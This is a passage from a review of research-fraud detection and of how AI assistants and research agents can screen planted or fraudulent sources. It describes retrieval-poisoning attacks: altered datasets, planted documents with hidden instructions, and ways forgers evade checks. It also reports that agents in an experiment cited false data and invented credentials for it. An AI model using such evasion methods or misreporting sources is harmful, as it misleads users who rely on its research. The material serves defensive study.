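An author can pass all these checks by citing real papers that have nothing to do with the claim, as citation sellers already do. A forger can also upload the invented paper to a repository that issues DOIs, and the lookup will then succeed. Some citation sellers hide real references from human readers. Besançon describes references in white text, which only software reads, and "sneaked" references, which appear in the record a journal sends to Crossref but not in the article. To find the sneaked ones, an investigator has to compare the article's reference list with the Crossref record.

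### Journals that cite one another too much

Citation cartels consist of real papers and references, so investigators have to detect them from the pattern of citations. This is hard because journals in the same field cite one another heavily for good reasons. In *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020) tried three standard programs for finding tightly connected groups. None of the groups the programs found matched those that Clarivate had suspended for citation stacking.

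Their own algorithm, CIDRE (Citation Donors and Recipients), first estimates how much citation is normal. This estimate is the null model, a picture of what the network would look like if only a journal's field and size mattered. CIDRE then works as follows:

1. It counts the citations from each journal to every other journal's papers from the previous two years, which are the ones that raise an impact factor.
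2. It sorts the journals into fields and calculates how many citations the null model would expect from each journal to each other one.
3. It keeps only the links that exceed this expectation by more than chance would explain. More than half of all citations along the link must also go to papers from the previous two years.
4. It gives each journal two scores. The donor score is the share of the citations a journal makes that go to the rest of the group over excessive links. The recipient score is the share of the citations it receives that arrive that way.
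5. It removes every journal with both scores below 0.15, recalculates the scores and repeats this until no more journals drop out. The journals that remain linked form a suspicious group if they exchange at least 50 citations.

Suppose that journals A, B and C belong to one field. Its journals make 10,000 citations in a year and receive 10,000, and 8,000 of these stay within the field. Journal A makes 500 citations. At the field's usual rate, 80% of them, or 400, should stay in the field. Journal B receives 200 of the field's 10,000 citations, or 2%, so the null model expects it to get 2% of A's 400, which is 8. If A makes 500 citations and receives 300, B makes 250 and receives 200, and C makes 300 and receives 400, the six links might look like this:

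| Link | Expected citations | Actual citations | Excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 8 | 90 | Yes |
| B to A | 6 | 60 | Yes |
| A to C | 16 | 18 | No |
| C to A | 7.2 | 9 | No |
| B to C | 8 | 7 | No |
| C to B | 4.8 | 6 | No |

CIDRE drops the last four links. Journal A's donor score is 90 ÷ 500 = 0.18 and its recipient score is 60 ÷ 300 = 0.20. B's donor score is 60 ÷ 250 = 0.24 and its recipient score is 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45. C has no excessive links, so both its scores are zero and CIDRE drops it. A and B remain as a group with 150 citations between them. Without the 90 citations from A, B's impact factor would be 45% lower.

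Kojaku and colleagues ran CIDRE on 48,821 journals and found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019. They report that, by the year of suspension, it had detected more than half of the journals suspended for anomalous citation. It found 12 of the 22 suspended groups, 11 of them by the year of suspension. Some misses were due to gaps in the data. In one case, the database no longer included the retracted papers behind the scheme, and CIDRE found the group once the researchers put them back.

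Most of the groups that CIDRE found had never been suspended, and some have innocent explanations. Papers in two crystallography journals cited a single paper in a third journal 594 times because it describes software that many crystallographers use, and the journals told authors to cite it. A journal on Keats and Shelley publishes a yearly bibliography of about 40 pages, which provided more than half of the citations behind seven other journals' impact factors. In 58% of the new groups, one paper or one author supplied more than a fifth of the citations within the group.

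Other groups of journals look worse on closer inspection. In a pair of mathematics journals with the same chief editor, 52 papers in one journal cited recent papers in the other. Of their 126 authors, 107 had never cited that journal before. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the journal pressured authors to add the citations. In a less clear case, two surgical journals required authors to cite a reporting guideline published in a third, and one of the guideline's authors was an editor at two of the three. A new version of the guideline appeared just as citations to the old one stopped counting toward the impact factor.

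A cartel that knows the method can spread its citations over more journals, so that each link stays close to the expected number or each score stays below 0.15, but this takes more partners and each gains less. CIDRE can be run on authors instead of journals, but there are far more authors, and Kojaku and colleagues warn that people couldn't inspect all the groups by hand.

### Editors, dates and co-authors

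Investigators can also look for patterns in how journals handle papers, as Richardson and colleagues did with the editors of PLOS ONE. Many journals print the dates they received and accepted each paper. Cabanac and colleagues studied these dates at *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, a long-running Elsevier journal that had topped their search for tortured phrases. The median time from submission to acceptance fell from 108 days in the volumes of early 2020 to 25 days a year later, by which time the journal was publishing almost three times as many papers.

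Many papers had also moved through the editorial process together. In one block, 30 papers were submitted, revised and accepted within a day of one another. A shared special issue deadline could explain some of this, since 23 of the 30 belonged to the same special issue, but three belonged to two other special issues and four were regular papers. Elsevier later asked experts to reassess about 400 of the journal's articles.

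Fast acceptance alone is weak evidence because some journals are efficient, and an editor can disguise a fast acceptance by waiting a few weeks. Co-author patterns have a similar weakness. People who buy places on the same paper seldom publish together again, but the same is true of many students and of specialists who meet on a single project. A mill could also sell the same customers several papers together to give them a history of collaboration.

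### Impossible numbers, wrong genes and reused pictures

Investigators can detect some forgeries with arithmetic. The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised, checks whether a reported average is possible. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 would give a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 would give 3.50, so no set of 20 answers gives 3.47.

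With 20 answers, a mean can end in only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so a mean invented at random would fail the test 80% of the time. With 50 answers it would fail 50% of the time, and with 100 or more it would always pass, because every pair of decimals is possible. The test also applies only to whole-number data such as ratings or counts.

A failed test proves that something in the report is wrong, but not that anyone cheated. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, 19 answers adding up to 66 would give a mean of 3.47, and the only mistake would be the stated number of answers. The same mean is also possible if each person's score is an average over five questions, which makes 100 answers in total. Investigators therefore ask for the data before drawing conclusions. A careful forger can pass the test by inventing a complete set of answers and calculating the mean from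 it, and a paper mill can pass by using real numbers from a public dataset.

Investigators can also check the genetic sequences in cancer papers. Many of these papers report switching off a gene with a short piece of genetic material, and they print that material's sequence. If the sequence doesn't match the named gene, the experiment can't have worked as described. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher in Sydney, found hundreds of such errors by looking up sequences in a public database. She and the computer scientist Cyril Labbé then built Seek&Blastn, which extracts a paper's sequences and looks them up automatically. Cabanac reports that a check of every article in two cancer journals found errors in 712 of about 3,400 papers, or 21%. This figure isn't an estimate of fraud, because honest researchers also mistype sequences or copy wrong ones from earlier papers. A paper mill can avoid the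 error by copying a correct sequence.

To find reused images, investigators can use software such as ImageTwin, which looks for pictures that appear more than once in a paper or across several papers. Besançon notes that forgers often rotate, crop or otherwise alter a picture to prevent a match, and an investigator then has to compare the two versions by eye. Besançon gives no error rates for the software. A match doesn't prove forgery, because authors sometimes reuse a picture openly, for instance when two experiments share the same control, or mix up files by accident. The check also fails when a forger uses an image generator to make a new picture for every paper, because there is no duplicate to find.

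### Retraction databases and lists of hijacked journals

Before any of these tests, an investigator can check whether someone has already flagged the paper by looking up its DOI in the Retraction Watch database, now part of Crossref, and reading the notice. A match doesn't always mean a retraction. Scancar and colleagues had to remove some of the database's entries because they were corrections, expressions of concern or reinstatements.

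The stated reasons for retraction need similar care. Scancar and colleagues found 5,657 retracted papers in PubMed with the tag "Paper Mill", but the tag records how Retraction Watch's staff interpreted the publisher's notice. Publishers investigate in different ways, and some notices are vague. Some retractions are also missing from the databases. The Problematic Paper Screener lists articles that the publisher EDP Sciences has retracted but that appear in neither the Retraction Watch database nor PubMed. A forger can exploit the delay before retraction by choosing a journal that rarely investigates.

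To detect a hijacked journal, an investigator compares its web address with a list of known clones, such as the Hijacked Journal Checker. The Screener searches reference lists for the names of 39 hijacked journals. It finds 2,385 papers that mention the *Turkish Journal of Computer and Mathematics Education* and 1,143 that mention *Sylwan*. But *Sylwan* is also a genuine Polish forestry journal, and a reference to it looks the same as a reference to the clone. To tell them apart, the investigator has to check whether the original journal's archive contains the cited article. A new clone won't be on any list until someone reports it, and the owner of a listed clone can move it to a new address.

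## Which detection methods can screen a retrieved document or a prompt?

Unlike an investigator, an AI assistant has to judge a few documents, or a single pasted reference, within seconds or minutes. Of the methods investigators use, lookups suit this job best because they can establish that a reference doesn't exist or that a journal has retracted the paper. Methods that look for patterns among journals, authors and citations are the least suitable, because they need a history that a new document doesn't have.

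### What each method needs

Whether a method is useful to an assistant depends on what input it needs, how soon after publication it works, whether it judges one document or a whole journal, and how easily a forger can evade it.

| Method | Input | When it starts to work | What it judges | How a forger can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference lookup | Title, authors, DOI | When databases list the paper | One reference | Upload the fake to a repository that issues DOIs |
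| Retraction lookup | DOI or exact title | After the notice, often years later | One paper | Choose a journal that rarely investigates |
| List of hijacked journals | Exact web address | After somebody reports the clone | One website | Move to a new address |
| Search for tortured phrases | Full text | At once | One document | Reword with a language model |
| Classifier trained on retracted papers | Title and abstract | At once | One document | Abandon the old templates |
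| Checks of averages, gene sequences and images | Full text and figures | At once | One document | Invent complete data or copy correct sequences |
| Links to retracted papers | Reference list | Once journals have retracted some of the references | One document | Leave those references out |
| Citation and co-author networks | Years of records | After a year or more | A group of journals or authors | Spread the citations or do without them |
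| Comparison of claim and source | The claim and the source's full text | At once | One claim | Write a fake that supports the claim |

Even an input as simple as a paper's reference list may be missing. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 3,001 papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and found that only 3 still had a reference section. A developer who wanted to count links to retracted papers in that collection would first have to get the reference lists from somewhere else.

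A verdict on a journal can help screen a single document if the assistant turns the verdict into a label. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tried a simple version that labelled documents by type of source and multiplied each one's similarity to the question by a weight, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. A planted post labelled as AI-generated, with a similarity of 0.80, would score 0.24, while a real paper with a similarity of 0.75 would score 0.71. But if a forger labelled the post as peer-reviewed, it would score 0.76 and rank above the paper.

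Even when the labels were accurate, planted documents fell only from 32% to 28% of the top five results, and for two of the ten questions they became more common. These percentages are rough because the collection had just 120 documents, but the weakness to false labels would remain in a collection of any size.

### Which transfers researchers have tested

Reference checkers are among the few methods that researchers have tried on both whole documents and single references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five free tools on three documents with 104 references, 33 of them bad. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the bad references but flagged 36 of the 71 genuine ones. The tool with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 genuine references and caught only 18 bad ones. Some errors arose when the software extracted references from a PDF, a step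 that is mostly unnecessary when a user pastes a reference into a prompt. A fabricated reference in a retrieved paper is weak evidence against the paper's findings, since the author may have included it by accident.

In the next table, "tested" means researchers have tried the method on that kind of input and checked the results against known answers or separate judgments. "Inferred" means the method works on published papers and should carry over if the assistant has the necessary input.

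| Method | Retrieved document | Text pasted into a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference lookup | Tested on reference lists, with many false alarms | Tested on single references, with good results from the best systems |
| Retraction lookup | Tested in search tools: helps but misses some | Tested in part: reliable once the assistant has identified the paper |
| List of hijacked journals | Inferred: needs the page's address | Inferred: little use if the user gives only the journal's name |
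| Search for tortured phrases | Inferred: works on full text | Inferred: a claim or reference is usually too short |
| Classifier trained on retracted papers | Inferred: suitable for ranking, too unreliable for rejection | Inferred: possible with an abstract, impossible with a bare claim |
| Checks of averages, gene sequences and images | Inferred: needs the results and figures | Inferred: possible only if the user pastes the relevant numbers or sequences |
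| Links to retracted papers | Inferred: tested on published papers, with weak results | Inferred: needs a lookup of the paper's references first |
| Citation and co-author networks | Inferred: can label a journal but not judge a new document | Inferred: same limits, once the assistant has identified the journal |
| Comparison of claim and source | Tested on AI-written answers, mostly against abstracts | Tested on claims with a named source, if its text is available |

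### A user pastes a claim with a reference

Suppose a user asks an assistant to explain a claim that magnesium tablets halve the time older people take to fall asleep, and includes a reference with two authors, a title, a journal, a year and a DOI. The reference may look the same whether the paper is missing, retracted, fraudulent or misquoted, and no single check covers all four cases.

| Check | No such paper | Retracted | Fraudulent but uncaught | Genuine but misquoted |
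|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up title, authors and DOI | Usually catches it | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it |
| Look up retraction status | Finds no record | Usually catches it | Passes it | Passes it |
| Screen the paper for signs of fraud | Has nothing to screen | May flag it | May flag it | Should pass it |
| Compare the claim with the paper | Has nothing to compare | Passes an accurate claim | Passes an accurate claim | Can catch it with the full text |

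*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a proposal for checking student dissertations, puts the checks in a practical order: whether the cited work exists, whether its details match the citation, and whether it supports the claim. Its pilot tested only the first two checks, on 100 references, 20 of them deliberately false. A retraction lookup fits well before the third check, since it takes one query and the assistant already has the DOI by then.

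If the magnesium paper doesn't exist, its DOI will normally lead nowhere or to another work, and a search for its title will find no match. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, came closest to testing this situation, because they gave each system only the text of a reference. They used 467 false references and 2,889 real ones. From memory alone, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 120 of the false ones. It caught 378 with the help of their CiteAnchor program, which searches different databases for papers, books and web pages, then compares the title, authors and other details separately. The model wrongly flagged 54 real references both with and without the program.

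A false reference often points to a real paper. Tong and colleagues traced 252 of 423 false references to a particular work, and in 185 of those cases only the author names were wrong. An assistant that found such an error in the magnesium reference should correct it and go on to the other checks, rather than tell the user that the study doesn't exist.

How a model interprets a failed search matters as much as whether it can search a database. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) allowed models up to five database lookups per reference. The models tended to call a reference fabricated as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks some real papers. The lookups raised the share of false references that GPT-5.1 caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of real references it wrongly flagged from 41% to 48%. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference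 only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts its details.

They also built a system that applied fixed rules first and passed only unresolved references to a model. It caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged about 4% of real ones. These figures are probably a best case, since the team developed the rules alongside the test.

New papers are harder to verify. Without lookups, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, because many appeared after its training data ended. Two newer Claude models wrongly flagged only 7% and 12%, but they may have seen the same records in training. Databases also add papers late, so a lookup may not confirm a reference to a study published last week.

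An assistant with no internet access could use Naser's classifier, which uses only the wording of the reference. Naser estimates that using it to choose which references to look up could cut lookups by 40 to 60%. But it was trained on references written by language models, so its accuracy on a human forger's work is unknown. Another model with web search checked 75 references labeled as invented in Naser's data and found that 8 were real.

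If the journal has retracted the magnesium paper, the existence check won't detect the problem, but the retraction lookup should find the notice. In Gracia's random sample of 400 retracted papers, the free index OpenAlex had records for 397 and marked 392 of them as retracted. The offline models that Thelwall tested identified far fewer retractions. However, every retraction in Gracia's sample was at least two years old, so OpenAlex may be less reliable for recent ones.

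The assistant then has to use what it has found. Gracia showed five models pairs of passages from EU law, one as first published and one with an official correction, and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, close to guessing. With labels giving each passage's date and status, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. A clear retraction label beside the magnesium paper might work as well, but Gracia's question drew attention to the correction, while a user who asks for an explanation of a sleep study doesn't ask about its status.

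A fraudulent paper that nobody has caught passes both lookups. The assistant could then run a classifier on the abstract, or fetch the full paper and check it for tortured phrases and impossible averages. A lookup often returns enough information to run Chen and colleagues' Pub-Guard-LLM, but that classifier relies partly on reputation, which a forger can buy or borrow. Giving it similar, legitimate papers for comparison lowered its F1 score from 76.2 to 49.9. A warning from this classifier is a reason to look for other magnesium trials, but it doesn't justify calling this one fraudulent.

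Comparing the claim with the paper won't expose the fraud either, because a fraudulent paper can say exactly what the user says it does.

In the last case, the trial is sound but found only a small benefit in people who lacked magnesium. The authors, journal and DOI are correct, so the assistant has to read the paper to catch the error. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) measures how often models make this kind of error when they answer biomedical questions. Two AI judges compared claims with the titles and abstracts of the papers cited for them. Of the cited papers that exist, 11% didn't support the claim according to one judge, and 16% according to the other. One judge found that only 41% of DeepSeek-V4's citations fully supported the claim and another 46% partially supported it.

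Human authors misquote papers too. *SemanticCite* (2025) cites an average error rate of 25% in prestigious science journals and criticises checks that read only the abstract. An abstract might report that magnesium improved sleep but leave the size of the effect to a table. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a competition in which systems must distinguish direct support from overstatement, such as the magnesium claim, and from papers that merely cover the same subject. They must also identify the paragraphs that justify the verdict.

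Exact quotations are easier to check because software can search the source for the same words. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers checked every quotation an AI tool gave. A matching quotation doesn't guarantee a fair summary, because the next sentence in the source may limit the finding. If the full text is behind a paywall, the assistant can at best tell the user that it compared the claim with the abstract.

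### Do papers that cite retracted work get retracted themselves?

Some publishers' tools, such as the Feet of Clay detector in the Problematic Paper Screener, flag papers that cite retracted work. Such a check would be convenient for an assistant because a paper's reference list is available the day the paper appears. A study from November 2026 tested how well this signal works.

*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) used an open collection of nearly two billion citation links, as it stood in January 2024. It covered 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 that no journal had yet retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi counted how many already retracted papers each one cited, then compared these fixed counts with retractions up to October 2026. This imitates real screening, in which nobody knows what journals will retract later, whereas a study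 that looks only backwards can make a signal seem more useful than it was at the time.

Of the 10.5 million papers, 218,561 (2.1%) cited at least one retracted paper. Journals later retracted 4,323 of the 10.5 million.

| Retracted papers cited | Papers | Later retracted, all papers | Later retracted, excluding reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,277,289 | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| 1 | 187,735 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
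| 2 | 23,200 | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 3 or 4 | 6,175 | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| 5 or more | 1,451 | 0.76% | 2.27% |

Papers that cited retracted work were almost nine times as likely to be retracted later. Some of this difference came from journals retracting many bad papers at once, since papers in the same journal often cite one another. But even among papers from the same journal and year, the odds were three times as high. Long reference lists didn't explain the difference.

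However, citing retracted work was a weak signal for finding bad papers. Of the papers that journals later retracted, 84% had cited no retracted work. When Mohasel Arjomandi ranked all papers by the number of retracted papers they cited, journals later retracted only nine of the top 1,000.

Review articles caused many false alarms. They cite many papers, sometimes to criticise them, and made up 70% of the papers with at least five retracted references. Leaving out reviews raised the number of later retractions in the top 1,000 from nine to 22. Mohasel Arjomandi added this comparison after seeing the results, so another study should confirm it.

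A journal's own retraction rate was sometimes a much better guide, but only while the journal was retracting papers in bulk. Of the 1,000 papers that ranked highest on this measure in September 2023, just before a large wave of retractions, journals later retracted 6.8%. For the top 1,000 four months later, the figure was 0.1%. An assistant that used last year's retraction rates to decide which journals to avoid could therefore avoid the wrong ones.

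### Why most flags can be wrong

Of the 218,561 papers that cited retracted work, journals later retracted 683. If later retraction is the test, flagging these papers was right only 0.3% of the time, or once in 320. The main reason is the low base rate. Journals later retracted about one paper in 2,400 overall, so even papers with nine times the usual risk were very likely to stay in print.

The test caught 683 of the 4,323 later retractions, or 15.8%. It also flagged 217,878 of the other 10,491,527 papers, or 2.1%. Suppose an assistant used a test with the same error rates on 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 were bad. It would correctly flag 158 bad papers and wrongly flag about 187 of the 9,000 sound ones, so 46% of its 345 flags would be right. That share is higher than in the original sample only because bad papers are much more common in this one.

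The 46% is only illustrative, because the test might catch a different share of bad papers on another subject, and sound papers in a field full of fraud may cite retracted work more often. The 0.3% also underestimates the share of flagged papers that are bad, because retractions undercount fraud. Biomedical papers retracted after January 2024 had typically been in print for about 2.7 years, roughly as long as the study's follow-up. Some of the apparent false alarms are therefore papers that journals will retract later or should have retracted already.

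A higher base rate doesn't help with the bad papers that a test misses. In the illustration, 842 of the 1,000 bad papers would pass, so the share of bad papers would fall only from 10% before the test to 8.7% among those that passed. An assistant that treated a pass as proof of quality would gain almost nothing.

The right base rate depends on the question. Chauhan points out that retracted papers are concentrated in contested and fraud-prone subjects. A flag therefore deserves more weight in those subjects, though no one knows any field's true share of bad papers.

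Reference checks have the same problem. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of references are false, only about 16% of flags from the best independent checker in their test would be right. CiteAnchor had fewer false alarms. If 2% of references are false and its error rates match those on Tong and colleagues' references, about 47% of its flags would be right.

CiteAnchor is better suited to checking references that a user has copied from a chatbot. If 20% of these were invented, roughly the share in GPT-4o's literature reviews, and CiteAnchor's error rates stayed the same, about 92% of its flags would be correct. The reference's date also matters. Xu and colleagues found that the share of model-written references that were invalid rose from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025. The models they tested had seen little or nothing from 2025 in training, so newer models should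 do better on works from that year. An assistant can seldom tell where a pasted reference came from, but it could ask the user.

### New documents and rare questions

Network methods can't screen a new document because nobody has cited it yet. Kojaku and colleagues' CIDRE program, for example, can't flag a group of journals until they have exchanged dozens of citations. It detected ten groups before Clarivate suspended them, which is fast for an investigation of journals. But AI-search services cited the invented posts in Liu and colleagues' experiment within days. Assistants may repeat a fake paper for a year before it has enough citations for a network test.

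A new paper's outgoing references are available sooner than citations to it, but the records can still lag. Mohasel Arjomandi's collection from January 2024 was nearly complete only up to September 2023, and it included a paper's references only if the publisher had sent them to Crossref. Being cited by a retracted paper was a slightly stronger warning than citing one, but new papers take time to be cited. If a new paper appears in a journal with a long record of suspicious citations, an assistant can use that record, but a preprint has no journal to judge.

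An attacker who targets one rare question can evade detection methods based on citation statistics. The attacker doesn't need the many citations it takes to raise an h-index, only a document that closely matches the question and persuades the assistant. That document can cite ten sound, famous papers and no retracted ones. If a few other fake papers cite it, their citations will not stand out among the thousands that a journal makes and receives each year. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) misled research agents in about half of their runs with a single altered dataset and no supporting fake papers.

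On a rare question, the planted document may be the only detailed source that the assistant finds. The share of bad documents among the results could then be close to 100%, even if almost all papers in the field are sound, so relying on the base rate for the whole field would make the assistant too trusting. The assistant can notice that nobody else has reported the finding, but the same is true of a genuine new discovery.

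## Do provenance checks protect AI assistants, and what do they cost?

In experiments, provenance checks can stop a research agent from adopting most planted evidence. In the most complete test so far, planted data affected 77% of the reports that agents wrote without special instructions, but only 9% when the agents first audited their data. The forger in that test supplied no supporting papers, which a paper mill could easily provide. Every check also takes time, and the broader ones reject sound research along with the fakes.

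### One altered dataset

Gyevnár and colleagues tested what happens when an agent finds a public dataset that somebody has altered. They chose five subjects: hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of driverless cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each subject, they made two altered versions of a real dataset, one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it. Each version came with a description arguing for the false result. One author altered the data, and another independently wrote the research questions, which didn't mention any dataset.

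Three commercial agents then researched the questions: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each question came in three wordings, and the team ran every combination five times, for 450 runs in total. They stored the false data in private repositories to keep it off the public web, and gave the agents a search tool that made the repositories look public.

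The agents downloaded the altered dataset in 84% of runs. In 49.56% of all runs, they used the false results in their report without a caveat, and in another 9.78% they used them with a caveat or partial warning. They flagged a problem with the data in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to poor methods or a reporting error. An agent recognised deliberate manipulation in just four runs. The contradicting and exaggerating versions misled agents about equally often, so the agents weren't simply accepting results they already expected.

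Some agents gave the altered data credentials it didn't have. One described it as a pre-registered study, meaning the researchers had published their plan in advance. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper had cited it, when the paper had cited only the original. Retrieving more evidence didn't always correct the mistake. Agents that found both versions sometimes questioned the methods of the genuine one, as the forger's description had encouraged them to do.

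Asking agents for a critical analysis led to false conclusions in 27% of runs, compared with 61% for the shortest wording. Much of the difference arose because agents downloaded the altered data less often or decided that it didn't suit the method requested. The critical wording didn't clearly make them better at spotting the forgery, which they flagged in 6% of runs, compared with 3% for the shortest wording, a difference that could easily be chance.

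### What the audit checked

In a second set of 450 runs, the team compared the shortest question alone with two defences. The first was a persona, an instruction to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The second added an audit of each dataset's provenance to the persona. The audit had five parts:

1. Look for credible publications that use the dataset.
2. Check signs of popularity, such as downloads, stars and citations.
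3. Calculate simple statistics, such as the mean and range, and look for anomalies.
4. Compare the dataset with others on the same subject.
5. Consider whether somebody may have manipulated it to distort the results.

| Share of runs in which the agent... | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| used the altered data in its analysis | 86% | 81% | 40% |
| let it affect the report, with or without a caveat | 77% | 55% | 9% |
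| flagged a problem with it | 8% | 31% | 77% |

With the persona, 16.67% of runs still had false results and no caveat, compared with none under the audit. The audit also changed what the agents thought was wrong. In 59% of audited runs, they identified manipulation and not just a flaw in the data. They still analysed the altered data in 40% of audited runs, but in most of these they then identified the manipulation or kept the results out of the report.

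The audit wrongly advised against a genuine dataset in three of its 150 runs, or 2%. All three datasets contained real statistical oddities. This false-alarm rate is low, but the test used well-known public data on five subjects, and the rate might be higher for messy data from a small research group.

Running several agents would catch more forgeries, because the three agents often missed different ones. If a warning from any one agent had been enough, the share flagged under the audit would have risen from 77% to 96%. Running all three would roughly triple the cost, and their false alarms would add up too.

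To find out which checks influenced the agents most, Gyevnár and colleagues used a statistical model to predict when an agent would rate a dataset as high-risk. For each check, they reported an odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds of a high-risk rating became as that check's result got worse. The ratio was about 648 for disagreement with other datasets, 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for a lack of credible papers and 30 for low popularity. With only 150 audited runs, these figures can't be precise. They also measure how much each check influenced the agents, which isn't quite the same as how well it identifies a forgery.

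Still, it makes sense that the first two checks matter most. To change a conclusion, the forger had to make the data disagree with the original, so a comparison with similar data directly tested the part that had changed. A lack of citing papers or downloads is much weaker evidence of forgery, because many honest datasets are new or obscure.

The forger in this experiment supplied no papers that used the altered data, which made the audit easier. A real forger could order such papers from a paper mill or insert a reference to the dataset in papers already on sale. Popularity is also easy to fake, because three of the four platforms in the study count the owner's own downloads. With these papers and inflated download counts, a forged dataset might seem trustworthy to an agent that ran the first two checks in the list.

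Comparison with other data is harder to defeat, but a forger could upload several datasets that agree with one another. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a test in which ten agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when several planted pages corroborated one another. The comparison also needs genuine data, which may not exist for a rare question.

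The experiment used only data in tables, so it doesn't show how well such an audit would work on papers. Zhu and colleagues' final check, which looked for evidence on a report's main claims but had no specific provenance steps, still let 20 to 58% of false conclusions through. An agent could compare a suspicious drug trial with other trials and check whether its reported averages are possible. Those steps would take more work than calculating the range of a column, especially if the authors haven't released their data.

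### Ranking sources by reliability

An audit examines a source after the agent has found it. Developers can also screen sources earlier with credibility-aware retrieval, which ranks or filters documents by how reliable they seem as well as how closely they match the question. It is hard to estimate reliability without relying on signals that forgers can fake.

The crudest estimates use those same marks. *DataRecycle* (2026), a system for collecting facts from web pages, gives each page a trust score that rises with its number of references, density of information and neutral tone. Its designers intend the score only for ranking, not as the probability that a claim is true. But a fake paper with a neutral tone and 40 real but irrelevant references would still score very well.

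Weighting by type of source has a similar weakness. In Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's small test, the weights raised the share of relevant documents in the top five results from 48% to 72% but barely reduced the share of planted ones. A developer who measured only relevance might have assumed that the system had become much safer.

In medicine, the type of study is a more informative label. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scored PubMed articles from 1 to 7 by publication type, with a bonus for recent ones. A language model then assessed each article's methods, including randomisation, missing data and blinding. The system also dropped articles whose findings conflicted strongly with the others' unless their methods scored well, and favoured studies of people similar to the patient in the question.

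With this ranking, the small model Llama 3 8B answered 44.0% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 32.6% with unranked articles. It scored 38.7% without relevant articles, so the unranked articles had made its answers worse. The other three models also did better with the ranking than with unranked articles, but by less.

The main experiments contained no planted papers, so these gains don't measure protection against fraud. A paper mill could describe an invented study as randomised and blinded and score highly on both. The bonus for recent work would also help the mill, because journals seldom retract a paper in its first year.

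Agreement between documents is harder to forge than a label. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use it to choose which documents a model may read:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately.
2. The system discards documents that don't contain an answer.
3. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
4. The system keeps the largest group of documents with no contradictions between them. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked search results.
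5. The model writes its final answer from that group.

Suppose five documents discuss how much sooner magnesium helps people fall asleep. Three give the answer as "a few minutes" and two as "half an hour", so the system keeps the three. If two documents gave each answer, it would keep the pair that included the top search result.

The team tested this with ten documents per question, one of which contained hidden instructions to give a wrong answer. On questions about recent news, GPT-4o-mini with ordinary retrieval answered 77% correctly without an attack and 49% when the attacker controlled the top result. ReliabilityRAG raised accuracy under attack to 70% and lowered accuracy without an attack by only one percentage point, to 76%. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for documents that contained false statements instead of instructions. They also prove that the system keeps all the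 genuine documents and none of the malicious ones if fewer than half are malicious and the model comparing answers makes no mistakes.

But both conditions can fail when the question is rare. Genuine documents that don't mention the subject drop out in step 2, leaving a majority of planted documents that all agree. This would have happened with the concepts that Liu and colleagues invented. Their posts also cast doubt on the assumption that an attacker will struggle to reach the top of the search results.

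Another approach scores sources by comparing their answers to factual questions. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object that reputation scores don't suit obscure sources and may not reflect accuracy. Their system draws an answer from each source to the same set of questions and takes a vote on each question. It then scores each source by how often its answers matched the vote, gives higher-scoring sources more weight, and repeats until the weights settle.

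For example, suppose three websites answer ten questions. Two agree with the vote on nine questions and the third on four, so their estimated reliabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The system multiplies each reliability by the number of sources, which is three, and subtracts one to get weights of 1.7, 1.7 and 0.2. The third site's vote then counts less than an eighth as much as either of the others. A little-known site could earn a high weight by being right, even without citations or a famous name.

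Hwang and colleagues found that the method beat ordinary retrieval and simple voting when some sources were much less accurate than others. It would be less safe against a group of fake sites that answered every question alike, because their agreement could raise one another's ratings. A forger could also publish accurate material for a year and then add one false claim.

Reliability can also vary within a document, since a fake paper may contain dozens of true statements and one false result. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits documents into single facts, such as "magnesium – shortens – time to fall asleep", and has a language model rate the credibility of each one. It keeps the facts that are both credible and relevant, and it outperformed earlier methods on three sets of questions that required several steps of reasoning. *CrAM* (2024) instead keeps documents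 whole and reduces the model's attention to text with a low credibility score. This raised the number of exactly correct answers by over 20% on two datasets.

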